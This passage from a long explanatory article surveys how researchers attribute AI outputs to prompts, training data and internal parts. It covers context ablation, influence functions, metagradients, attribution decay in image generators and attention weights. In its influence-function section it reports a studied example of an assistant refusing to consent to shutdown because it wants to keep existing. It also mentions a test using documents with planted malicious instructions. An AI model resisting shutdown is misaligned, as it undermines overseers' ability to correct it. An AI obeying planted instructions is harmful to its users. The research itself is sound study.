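Without the penalty, and with every combination equally represented, the fit gives document A a weight of 2.15 and document B a weight of 2.25. Like the Shapley value, it credits both documents, but the weights are in log-odds, so they are not shares of the answer. The fit is also poor, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either document is enough. It predicts a probability of 0.24 with neither document, when the true figure is 0.10. It also predicts that removing A from the full prompt would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.74, when the real drop is from 0.90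 to 0.89.

Yuan and colleagues saw the same splitting when they ran ContextCite on their reports. If the prompt contained a copy of the fact, the passage in the answer key scored about a third as high as such passages did without a copy. All the copies together scored about as high as a single passage would have.

The method works best when nothing else can substitute for a source. In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used documents with hidden malicious instructions that changed the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

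Another way to reduce the number of runs is to remove large blocks of text first, then test smaller pieces inside the blocks that mattered. Creative Commons describes a method called AttriBoT that works this way. If A and B were in different blocks, this search could miss both, because removing either block would change almost nothing.

### What goes in the gap

As with Steerling's prompt scores, the result depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences but note that they could have used a placeholder instead. Yuan and colleagues cover text with a grey box, or replace it with the word "masked" when the model reads plain text. A visible gap can affect the answer. If a prompt says that the moon's diameter is "[masked]", a model may reply that the figure is missing, but if the sentence is deleted, the model may answer from memory.

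Inside a model, later layers expect a number in every position, so researchers have to supply one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a reference collection of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, as in activation patching.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions.
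- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the embeddings of the input, which disturbs every activation that follows.

If part of a model outputs 7 for the question about Dallas, 6 for the question about Oakland, and 5 on average over many unrelated prompts, then zero ablation changes its output for the Dallas question by 7, mean ablation by 2, and resampling from the Oakland question by 1. Zero ablation removes everything the part does, including what it does for every prompt. Mean ablation removes only the difference between its output for the Dallas question and its average output, and resampling removes only the difference between its outputs for the two questions.

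Resampling can therefore miss parts of the model that are essential to the answer. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), one prompt names Angela Merkel and the other names Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts that distinguish the two people. It misses the parts that identify the subject as a political leader or the expected answer as a country, because these behave the same way in both runs.

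Zero has a different weakness because it is an arbitrary value that does not represent "no information" to the model. All the parts of a transformer write to a shared set of numbers that later parts read, so zeroing even an irrelevant part can push later ones outside their normal range, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). Averages disturb the model less, but some researchers object that they also create states that no real prompt would produce. Resampled values come from a real prompt, but combining them with activations from another prompt may also create an unusual state.

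In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the results depended on the values that replaced the ablated parts. The paper studies circuits, which are groups of internal parts that together perform a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. With averages as replacements, accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.68. With zeros, it collapsed almost completely in the larger models. The researchers also tested whether a circuit did better on the range of inputs they had extracted it from. They found a small, statistically significant advantage in every model with resampled values, no significant advantage in any model with averages, and none with zeros. They concluded that the advantage came from the resampled values, not from specialisation in the circuits.

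*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices needed to specify an ablation experiment, including what replaces the removed part, which token positions to ablate, and how finely to divide the model into parts. A statement that "removing this attention head changed the answer" is hard to check without knowing these choices.

### Attribution decay in image generators

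Dai and Gifford, at MIT, found a way to run exact leave-one-out tests on a diffusion model's training data without retraining the model. Diffusion models make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026) describes the method, which builds on their 2024 preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*.

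Dai and Gifford built a generator they call a diffusion ensemble. It consists of many diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averages their predictions at every step. To remove an image from the training data, they switch off every model trained on it, leaving only models that the image did not affect.

They also have to make sure that this doesn't remove any other image completely. With four models, for example, they could assign each image to a different pair. There are six possible pairs, so this works for up to six images. Switching off models 1 and 2 then removes only the image assigned to that pair, because every other image is still represented in model 3, model 4 or both. Twenty models with ten per image would in principle be enough for 184,756 images.

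For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed one unit of training data at a time and generated the image again from the same random noise. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They then took the largest change that any single removal caused, which they call the counterfactual radius. If the radius is close to zero, no single unit made much difference.

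They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, so each tenfold increase in data shrinks the radius by about the same proportion. The fit was good for pixel-by-pixel change (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and weaker for change in the image's content (0.59). They call this trend attribution decay, and it also appeared when the unit was a person or an artist.

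Two images illustrate the trend. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a significantly different image. A second ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left that image largely unchanged.

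Dai and Gifford tested two other plausible explanations for the trend. The ensemble might be responsible, since switching off models also discards some of what they learned from other images. To check, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and the radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. The trend might also arise because one image is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. They therefore divided the digits into 96 groups and removed a whole group at a time, which kept the fraction constant. The radius again fell as the training set grew, from 256 to 8,192 images.

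Whether the paper's title is right to say "often" depends on how small a change counts as no change. In the one experiment where an exact match was feasible, with digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 generated images (about 0.4%) stayed identical whichever unit the researchers removed. The largest training set was also far smaller than those of commercial generators, which can contain about a billion images. The trend suggests that single images matter even less at that scale, but Dai and Gifford did not test such a generator. They also note that around one in a million images from large generators is a near-copy of a training image, and such an output may well be attributable.

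Suppose a company credits a painter with 12% influence on an image, meaning that the image would have been noticeably different without their work. Given this result, that claim is probably false for a generator trained on a very large collection. The result does not show that artists collectively contributed nothing, because Dai and Gifford removed only one unit at a time. They suspect that the radius shrinks because the model learns the same features from many training images, which is the problem of documents A and B on a much larger scale. Dai acknowledged in an interview for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) that removing every artwork would leave no model at all. A Shapley-style rule could still give each of a thousand interchangeable artists a thousandth of the credit, without implying that any one of them changed the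 image.

Removing an artist completely from the training data is also hard. Yavuz asked whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its developer had removed all of Hockney's work. Dai thought it might, because parodies and other indirect traces of the painting could remain in the data. If it could, the experiment would show that the model didn't need Hockney's own files, but not that Hockney had no influence on the image.

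Dai and Gifford suggest that their finding could weaken copyright claims by refuting "access", the legal requirement that the alleged copier had the original. That seems to go too far, since the developer had the work and trained on it. Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for the training itself. Dai finds it ironic that, if training on people's work is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who commented in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), expects attribution to fail for the models people care about, which would leave courts to assess copying by other means.

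According to MIT, it is not yet known whether language models show the same decay. Dai and Gifford think other kinds of model are likely to show it, because the redundancy is in the data.

### Asking the model what it relied on

If a chatbot could accurately report which sources changed its answer, users wouldn't need to run these experiments. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They asked the models short factual questions and added a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's guess. The model had to end each reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or saying "none".

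To check whether the line was true, Zhou and colleagues asked each question four more times without the added information. They counted the information as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer in three or four reruns, or had never adopted the suggestion. They discarded cases where the reruns split evenly.

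The models' score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model credits information that was influential and how often it doesn't credit information that wasn't. A model that always writes "none" gets 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second, so it scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine acknowledged only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also acknowledged 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so users could learn very little from its acknowledgments about which suggestions had influenced it.

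Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models with a method called CREDIT. They replaced only the final line of each model's own replies with what the reruns had shown, then trained the model on the corrected replies. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On the larger set of questions they had used for the eleven leading models, the three main trained models scored 0.79–0.81, still well above all eleven.

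Simpler remedies failed. Telling Qwen3-8B, one of the models, to name information only if the answer would change without it raised its score only from 0.49 to 0.51. Training the same model to state in its reasoning when a suggestion had influenced it partly worked for the reasoning, which scored 0.74, but the final line, which is what the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

The task is easier than the headline scores suggest, because a crude rule also does well. The rule credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and it scores 0.76–0.89 because a model rarely gives the wrong suggested answer without the suggestion. But a user can already see whether the answer matches, and wants to know whether the model would have given it without the suggestion. The more convincing result is that training raised the three main models' scores from 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82 among answers that matched the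 suggestion, where the crude rule is no better than guessing.

The trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one of every six scored replies across several kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases of undeserved credit and found that in 48 of them, the information agreed with an answer the model would have given anyway. Training only on users' suggestions lowered the model's score for reporting its reliance on the output of software tools from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either suggestions or nothing. The full training barely helped when the information came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot.

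Zhou and colleagues define influence by removing one source at a time, so their method has the same problem with duplicate sources. If a retrieved passage and a tool supplied the same answer, removing only one would change nothing. By their definition the accurate report would be "none", even for a model that could not have answered without at least one of them. They tested several sources together only when the sources conflicted, so their results don't show how often this would mislead users. For high-stakes uses, they advise rerunning the model without each source as well as reading its statement, but here a rerun would reveal the dependence only if it removed both sources at once.

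## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Removing sources one at a time takes a separate run for each. A gradient takes far less computation, because one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the sensitivity of an output to every number in the input. But the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which may be very different from the effect of removing a source.

### Input gradients

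A simple model shows how much the effect of a small change in an input can differ from the effect of setting that input to zero. Let x measure how strongly an email resembles spam, and let the model's probability that it is spam be p = sigmoid(10x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At x = 1, p is 0.99995. The gradient of p there is 10 × p × (1 − p), about 0.00045, so lowering x by 0.01 lowers p by only 0.000005. Setting x to 0 lowers p to 0.5, a drop of 0.50. Estimating that drop from the gradient would give 0.00045, which is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

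Both numbers are correct. The curve is almost flat at x = 1 because p has nearly reached its maximum, which researchers call saturation. For the same reason, the gradient of the probability tends to be tiny for any answer with a probability close to 1.

The logit here is 10x, so it doesn't saturate. Its gradient is 10 everywhere, and setting x to 0 lowers it by exactly 10. Readers therefore need to know whether a gradient score refers to a probability or a logit.

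Nobody can change a word by one per cent, so software computes the gradient for each number in the word's embedding, often thousands of them, and combines the results into one score. It might use the gradient's overall size, which doesn't show whether the word made the answer more or less likely. Or it might multiply each result by the corresponding number in the embedding and add up the products, which keeps the sign. The two methods can rank the same words differently. A slightly altered embedding also usually corresponds to no word, so the gradient describes the model's response to an input that no user could type.

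### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, the method behind Steerling's prompt scores, gets around saturation by averaging the sensitivity along a straight path from the baseline b to the real input x. For part j of the input:

score(j) = (x_j − b_j) × the average, along the path, of the gradient of the output with respect to part j

In the spam example with a baseline of 0, five evenly spaced points give a good approximation:

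| Point on the path (x) | Gradient of p |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.966 |
| 0.3 | 0.452 |
| 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 0.7 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 |

The average is 0.499 and the distance from the baseline is 1, so the score is 0.499. With more points, the score approaches the true difference of 0.50. Nearly four fifths of the total comes from the first point, where x is far from its actual value.

The score is a difference from the baseline, so it changes when the baseline does. The same input to the same model scores 0.007 with a baseline of x = 0.5 and 1.00 with a baseline of x = −1. With the usual black baseline for images, a black pixel always scores zero because x_j − b_j is zero, even if the picture is of a black cat and the model's answer is "black cat".

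### What the scores can't reveal about nearby inputs

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that more of a feature would raise the output, and that a zero score doesn't necessarily mean that the feature doesn't matter, although people often draw both conclusions. Their theorems cover every method with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. The other is linearity, which means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

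The problem is easiest to see with one feature. Three lenders' models each give an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline income of 0 and 0.7 at an applicant's actual income of 1. In the first model, the probability rises steadily and keeps rising beyond 1. In the second, it reaches 0.7 halfway and stays there. In the third, it climbs to 0.9 and is falling by the time income reaches 1. Completeness makes the income score 0.5 in all three, but a small raise would increase the applicant's chance of approval with the first lender, leave it unchanged with the second and reduce it with the third.

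Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this by showing that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. So no rule based on the score alone can reliably detect whether a model responds to a feature. A rule's sensitivity (its worst-case chance of detecting a response that exists) and specificity (its worst-case chance of correctly finding none) can add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves with 0.5 for each.

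The proof requires a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models whose behaviour can vary freely outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. If we know the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the scores are informative.

To test whether the worst case occurs in networks that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images no method they tried did much better than chance. They also proved that for a family of very simple curves, with a suitable baseline, the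 score has the opposite sign from the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured outcome. But effects that cancelled out between the baseline and the input could equally have produced those values. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input and rerunning the model. For a handful of features, this takes little compute and requires no theory of how to divide credit among them.

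Integrated gradients still correctly divides up the total difference from a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Errors arise when someone uses either number to predict something else.

### Deriving the influence function

There is a stronger case for using a shortcut with training data, because the alternative is to retrain the model. Koh and Liang's influence function is a gradient with respect to the weight of a training example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the formula, which takes three steps to derive. The derivation starts with a model whose parameters minimise the average loss over n training examples, and gives one example, z, a small extra weight ε.

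1. At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds ε × g_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. The total is no longer zero, so the parameters are no longer at a minimum.
2. The parameters have to shift until the gradient of the average loss cancels the added term. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, with one entry for each pair of parameters. It gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. A shift Δ changes the gradient by HΔ, so HΔ = −ε × g_z, and Δ = −ε × H⁻¹g_z.
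3. The loss on the query, the output under investigation, changes by its own gradient g_q multiplied by the shift. Dividing by ε gives the rate of change:

influence of z on the query = − g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The small T means the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. A negative result means more weight on z would lower the query's loss, so z helps the model produce that output. Some software reverses the sign, so that a positive score marks a helpful example. It helps to check which convention applies before calling an example harmful.

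Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The ten earners from the discussion of outliers, nine on 30,000 and one on 3 million, illustrate the error in this extrapolation. Their mean, 327,000, is a one-parameter model that minimises the average of half the squared distance to each income. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the highest earner is 327,000 − 3,000,000 = −2,673,000. The formula predicts that removing this person lowers the mean by a tenth of that, 267,300, to 59,700. The true mean of the other nine is 30,000, so the predicted change is in the right direction and 90% of the right size. With a million earners the error would be negligible. But this model is about as easy a case as possible, because it has a single minimum and the calculation starts exactly there.

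### Why the Hessian matters

A tempting simplification is to leave out the Hessian and multiply the two gradients directly. This can reverse the ranking. Take a model with two parameters, a query gradient of (1, 1), and a Hessian with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Examples A and B have training gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 1):

| Example | Product of the gradients | Influence function | Influence function with damping of 100 |
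|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.01 |

Example A matters ten times as much as B by the plain product, but only a tenth as much by the influence function. A has a large gradient for the first parameter, but the average loss curves so sharply in that direction that even a small change would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the data. The parameter therefore moves by only a hundredth of the gradient. The loss curves much less in B's direction, so B's effect is not reduced as much.

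The plain product estimates what one further training step on the example would do, whereas the influence function estimates where the parameters would settle once the opposing gradients from all the other examples balanced that example's gradient. In the clothing classifier that Li and colleagues studied, the rankings by these two quantities were nearly uncorrelated.

The last column of the table shows damping, a setting that published scores often depend on. In a neural network the Hessian may have no inverse, because some directions are flat or curve downwards. Koh and Liang addressed this with damping, which adds a constant to every diagonal entry. In this example, any damping above 10 makes A rank first again. Deng and colleagues report that the constant is difficult to choose without a ground truth, and that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate. Two analysts with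 the same model, data and formula could therefore name different training examples as the most influential if they chose different constants.

### What the main methods approximate

The full Hessian of a large language model is too large to store, let alone invert, so every practical method relies on approximation. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library that implements several of these methods, and they sort the methods by how much of the training process each one follows.

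| Method | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Products of the query and training gradients, added up over saved copies of the model | How a change at one training step alters the later steps |
| TRAK | Influence scores for a linear imitation of the network, using compressed gradients | Curvature that the imitation lacks, and detail lost in compression |
| EK-FAC | The influence function, with the Hessian approximated layer by layer | Interactions between layers |
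| SOURCE | The derivative through training, divided into a few segments | Changes in gradients and curvature within a segment |
| MAGIC | The exact derivative through every training step | The difference between a tiny change in weight and a large one |

TracIn treats training as a series of small steps and estimates how much the steps on one example lowered the query's loss. If the dot products of the example's and the query's gradients at three saved copies of the model are 12, 6 and 2, and the step size is 0.01 each time, the score is 0.20. The score is a plausible account of what happened during training, but it doesn't estimate the effect of removing the example, because the model might have learned the same thing from other examples.

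TRAK relies on large networks behaving almost linearly when their parameters change only slightly. It shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection, computes the scores from those lists, and usually averages over several trained models.

EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates it to make it manageable. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds its approximation from two tables of a million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. LiSSA, an older alternative, refines its estimate in small steps and may need thousands of them.

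*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) doesn't use the inverse of the Hessian. It treats the whole training run as one long formula that takes the weights of the training examples and gives the query's loss. It works backwards through the run, restoring the model's state at each step and calculating how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final loss through that step. It then adds up these contributions. The result is called a metagradient, a gradient through the training process. The method doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum.

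Three requirements limit its use. The software must be able to repeat the run exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. A small change in an example's weight must have a well-behaved effect, which is not true of many standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom can often avoid this problem by training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the attribution there, but then the examples used in those steps get no score. Each query also needs its own backward run, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

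Because it fixes the randomness, MAGIC estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. An author may instead want to know what would happen if the developer trained again without a certain book. That new run would involve new random choices, so the answer is an average over many such runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would provide this answer, though it would take several times as much compute.

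### What influence functions estimate in neural networks

The derivation assumes a single minimum that training has reached. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the formula estimates in such cases. They retrained several kinds of model 20 times, leaving out a different random example each time, and divided the gap between the formula's estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

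Two of the parts are ordinary errors, from treating curves as straight lines and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. These turned out to be small. Most of the disagreement came from the other three:

- A network retrained from scratch can settle in a different minimum from one that continues from the finished parameters, and the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the finished model.
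- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- If the developer stopped early, retraining for longer improves the model on everything, which has nothing to do with the missing example.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are a good estimate of something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises

change in the model's predictions on the training data − ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the finished parameters

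Here λ is the damping constant. Minimizing this objective makes the finished model slightly worse on one example, z, while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that both penalties are zero at the finished model. The finished model therefore counts as optimal before z is taken into account, even if its training stopped early.

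For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the actual changes after retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. Across five kinds of network, the correlation with retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, and the correlation with the proximal Bregman response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Part of the poor match with retraining is probably noise, since one digit among thousands has a tiny effect that small differences between training runs could outweigh. Influence functions and retraining agreed well for logistic regression, which has a single minimum.

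Bae and colleagues regard this as good news because the quantity is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. That is fair for a developer cleaning a dataset, but the quantity is much less helpful to a publisher who is told that an article "influenced" an answer and takes this to mean that the model would have answered differently if it had never been trained on the article. Even a precisely computed influence function doesn't estimate that effect.

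### Influence functions in language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to models with up to 52 billion. In the paper's best-known example, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and refuses, saying it would like to go on existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top training passages only shared strings such as "continue existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

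Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also found that a passage's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query. A search for similar text would probably still rank such a passage highly, so the scores measured more than similarity.

But the scores are weak evidence about why the assistant refused. The assistant had been fine-tuned (trained further), but Grosse and colleagues computed influence for the model before that. They could search only a fraction of the training data, so they may have missed more influential passages. They also used only some of the parameters, and checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retraining. They acknowledged these limits at the start of the paper, but people can easily leave them out when they repeat the story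 about Hal.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took a more sceptical view in a later paper, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on a mixture of harmless instructions and 20 harmful ones. They then gave the models harmful requests and checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. With 20 harmless examples in the mixture, three gradient-based methods succeeded in 83–95% of cases. With 230 harmless examples, their success rate on Llama 2 fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected from picking an example at random.

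In one case the model explained how to commit insider trading. One method traced the reply to advice on recycling paper, and two others traced it to an explanation of linear regression. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations, without gradients, traced it to instructions for identity theft. This comparison succeeded in about 98% of cases overall.

Li and colleagues blame the poor results on three things: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. But their test measures whether a method finds examples of the expected kind, and they did not remove examples one by one and retrain. For the harmful instructions, that expectation is reasonable. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training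 on the mixture and with under 1% after training on harmless examples alone, so the 20 examples did cause the behaviour as a group. In their other tasks, they assumed that a question about one type of grammar exercise, for example, should trace to training examples of the same type, which gives an advantage to methods that look for similar text. The gradient methods did do well on simple arithmetic problems, where they found the right category 94–99% of the time.

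### The best results against actual retraining

The most direct tests of whether scores predict the effects of removing training data involve retraining. Researchers retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random subset of the data each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the query's loss. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted changes rank the subsets in the same order as the actual changes.

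By this measure, metagradients are much more accurate than earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC and roughly zero for earlier methods.

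Quirke and colleagues, who work mostly at the research organisation EleutherAI, made the most useful comparison, because they ran four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times:

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar, which compresses gradients from a single copy of the model | 0.18 |

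The drop from the first row to the second is very large. A report might call all four numbers "influence scores", but only the first comes close to predicting the effect of retraining.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this success extends, using 300 retrained models for each test. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on children's stories, MAGIC's correlation was at least 0.995 with either 1% or 5% of the examples removed. For an image classifier trained from scratch, it was 0.91 at 1% and 0.78 at 5%. The decline with larger removals is expected, because a derivative describes small changes. The estimates may therefore be less accurate for removing all the news articles in a training set than for removing a single picture by an artist.

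Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. One backward run can measure a weighted mixture of queries, and they used 100 such runs to estimate scores for 500 queries. The correlation fell to 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the story model. These were the best results among the less compute-intensive methods they compared, but they are far below 0.9. A company that promised a metagradient for every answer from a busy chatbot would have to pay for several training runs per answer or accept a similar loss of accuracy.

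Results for larger models are scarcer. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained the model without the top-scoring 10% of tokens. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This shows that the selected tokens mattered far more as a group than random tokens did, but it does not test whether MAGIC ranked them correctly within the group.

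All the language models in these tests were fine-tuned on fairly small collections, so the tests don't show which of the trillions of words in a commercial model's original training data shaped an answer. MAGIC and SOURCE need records from the training process, so an outsider who has only the finished model, even one with public parameters, can't use these methods to study its original training. EK-FAC and TrackStar can work from the finished model, but the outsider would still need the training data.

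### Attribution patching and attribution graphs

Researchers who study the inside of a model face the same problem of cost. Activation patching takes a separate run for each part that they want to test. Attribution patching estimates all of those results from one run on each of two prompts and one backward pass. For each part:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient of the output with respect to that activation

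An attention head might output 7 for the question about Dallas and 6 for the question about Oakland. If the gradient of the "Sacramento" logit with respect to the head's output is −2, replacing the 7 with the 6 should raise the logit by (6 − 7) × (−2) = 2. A real head outputs a list of numbers, so the software calculates this product for each number and adds the results.

Attribution patching is also a straight-line extrapolation, so saturation can make its estimates wrong. If the probability of an answer depended on a head as in the spam example, and patching moved x from 1 to 0, the estimated drop would be 0.00045 instead of 0.50. A sensible procedure is to shortlist parts with attribution patching and then actually patch them. That will reveal parts that the method overrated, but it won't recover a part that saturation kept off the list. Averaging the gradient over several points between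 the two activations, as integrated gradients does, reduces this risk but requires more runs.

An attribution graph maps how a model's internal parts fed into one another while it produced one particular output. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to find the Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the layers that contain the neurons. It uses a much larger number of features, most of them inactive at any moment, to reproduce what those layers do. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their original values and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

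With those things fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the correction terms. If the Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2, which the graph shows as an arrow with a weight of 2. These sums are exact for the substitute model, but the real model might reach the same output in a different way. The experiment that suppressed the Texas features in the real model is therefore stronger evidence than the graph alone.

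In both techniques, "attribution" assigns credit to something inside the model, or inside its substitute, during a single run. A graph for the answer "Austin" may trace back to the word "Dallas" in the prompt, but none of its nodes represents a training document, so even a flawless graph wouldn't show a developer which web pages the model learned about Texas from. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from "Dallas" to the position where the answer appears.

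## Reading attention weights

An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given, but some other explanations rely almost entirely on them. Software records how much weight each retrieved document receives while the model writes its answer. It then uses the document's share of the total as a proxy for how much the document mattered, as Creative Commons describes. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the weights anyway. But the weights are mixing proportions, and a document's proportion can be very different from its effect on the answer.

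### From a weight to a contribution

When the model processes a position in the text, each attention head does the following:

1. It converts the list of numbers at every available position into three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the current position's query with each position's key. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length, which gives a score.
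3. It turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax: weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all available positions.
4. It multiplies each position's value by that position's weight and adds up the results.
5. It converts the sum back to the model's main format and adds it to the numbers at the current position.

The weights depend only on queries and keys, while the values determine what the head actually passes on. Suppose a head in the last layer has two positions to choose from, A and B, with scores of 2.2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At full weight, A's value would add 0.1 to the answer's logit and B's would add 5:

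| Token | Weight | Effect of its value at full weight | Contribution to the logit | Change in the logit if the token is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | +4.41 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.49 |

B has a ninth of A's weight but contributes more than five times as much. The last column differs again because the remaining weights must still add up to one after a token is removed. Without A, B's weight rises to 1 and the head adds 5 to the logit instead of 0.59, so the presence of A, which gets 90% of the attention, lowers the answer's logit.

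One remedy is to account for the size of the values, an idea that *Order in the Court* (2021) credits to Kobayashi and colleagues. This could correct the ranking of A and B, but size alone doesn't show whether a value raises or lowers the logit of a particular answer.

Each attention weight applies to a position in the text that the model is currently processing. In a deployed model, that text is the context, including the answer so far, so the weights cannot be used to identify training examples. If a retrieved article was also in the training data, the weight on it applies only to the copy in the prompt.

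### Many heads, mixed positions and attention sinks

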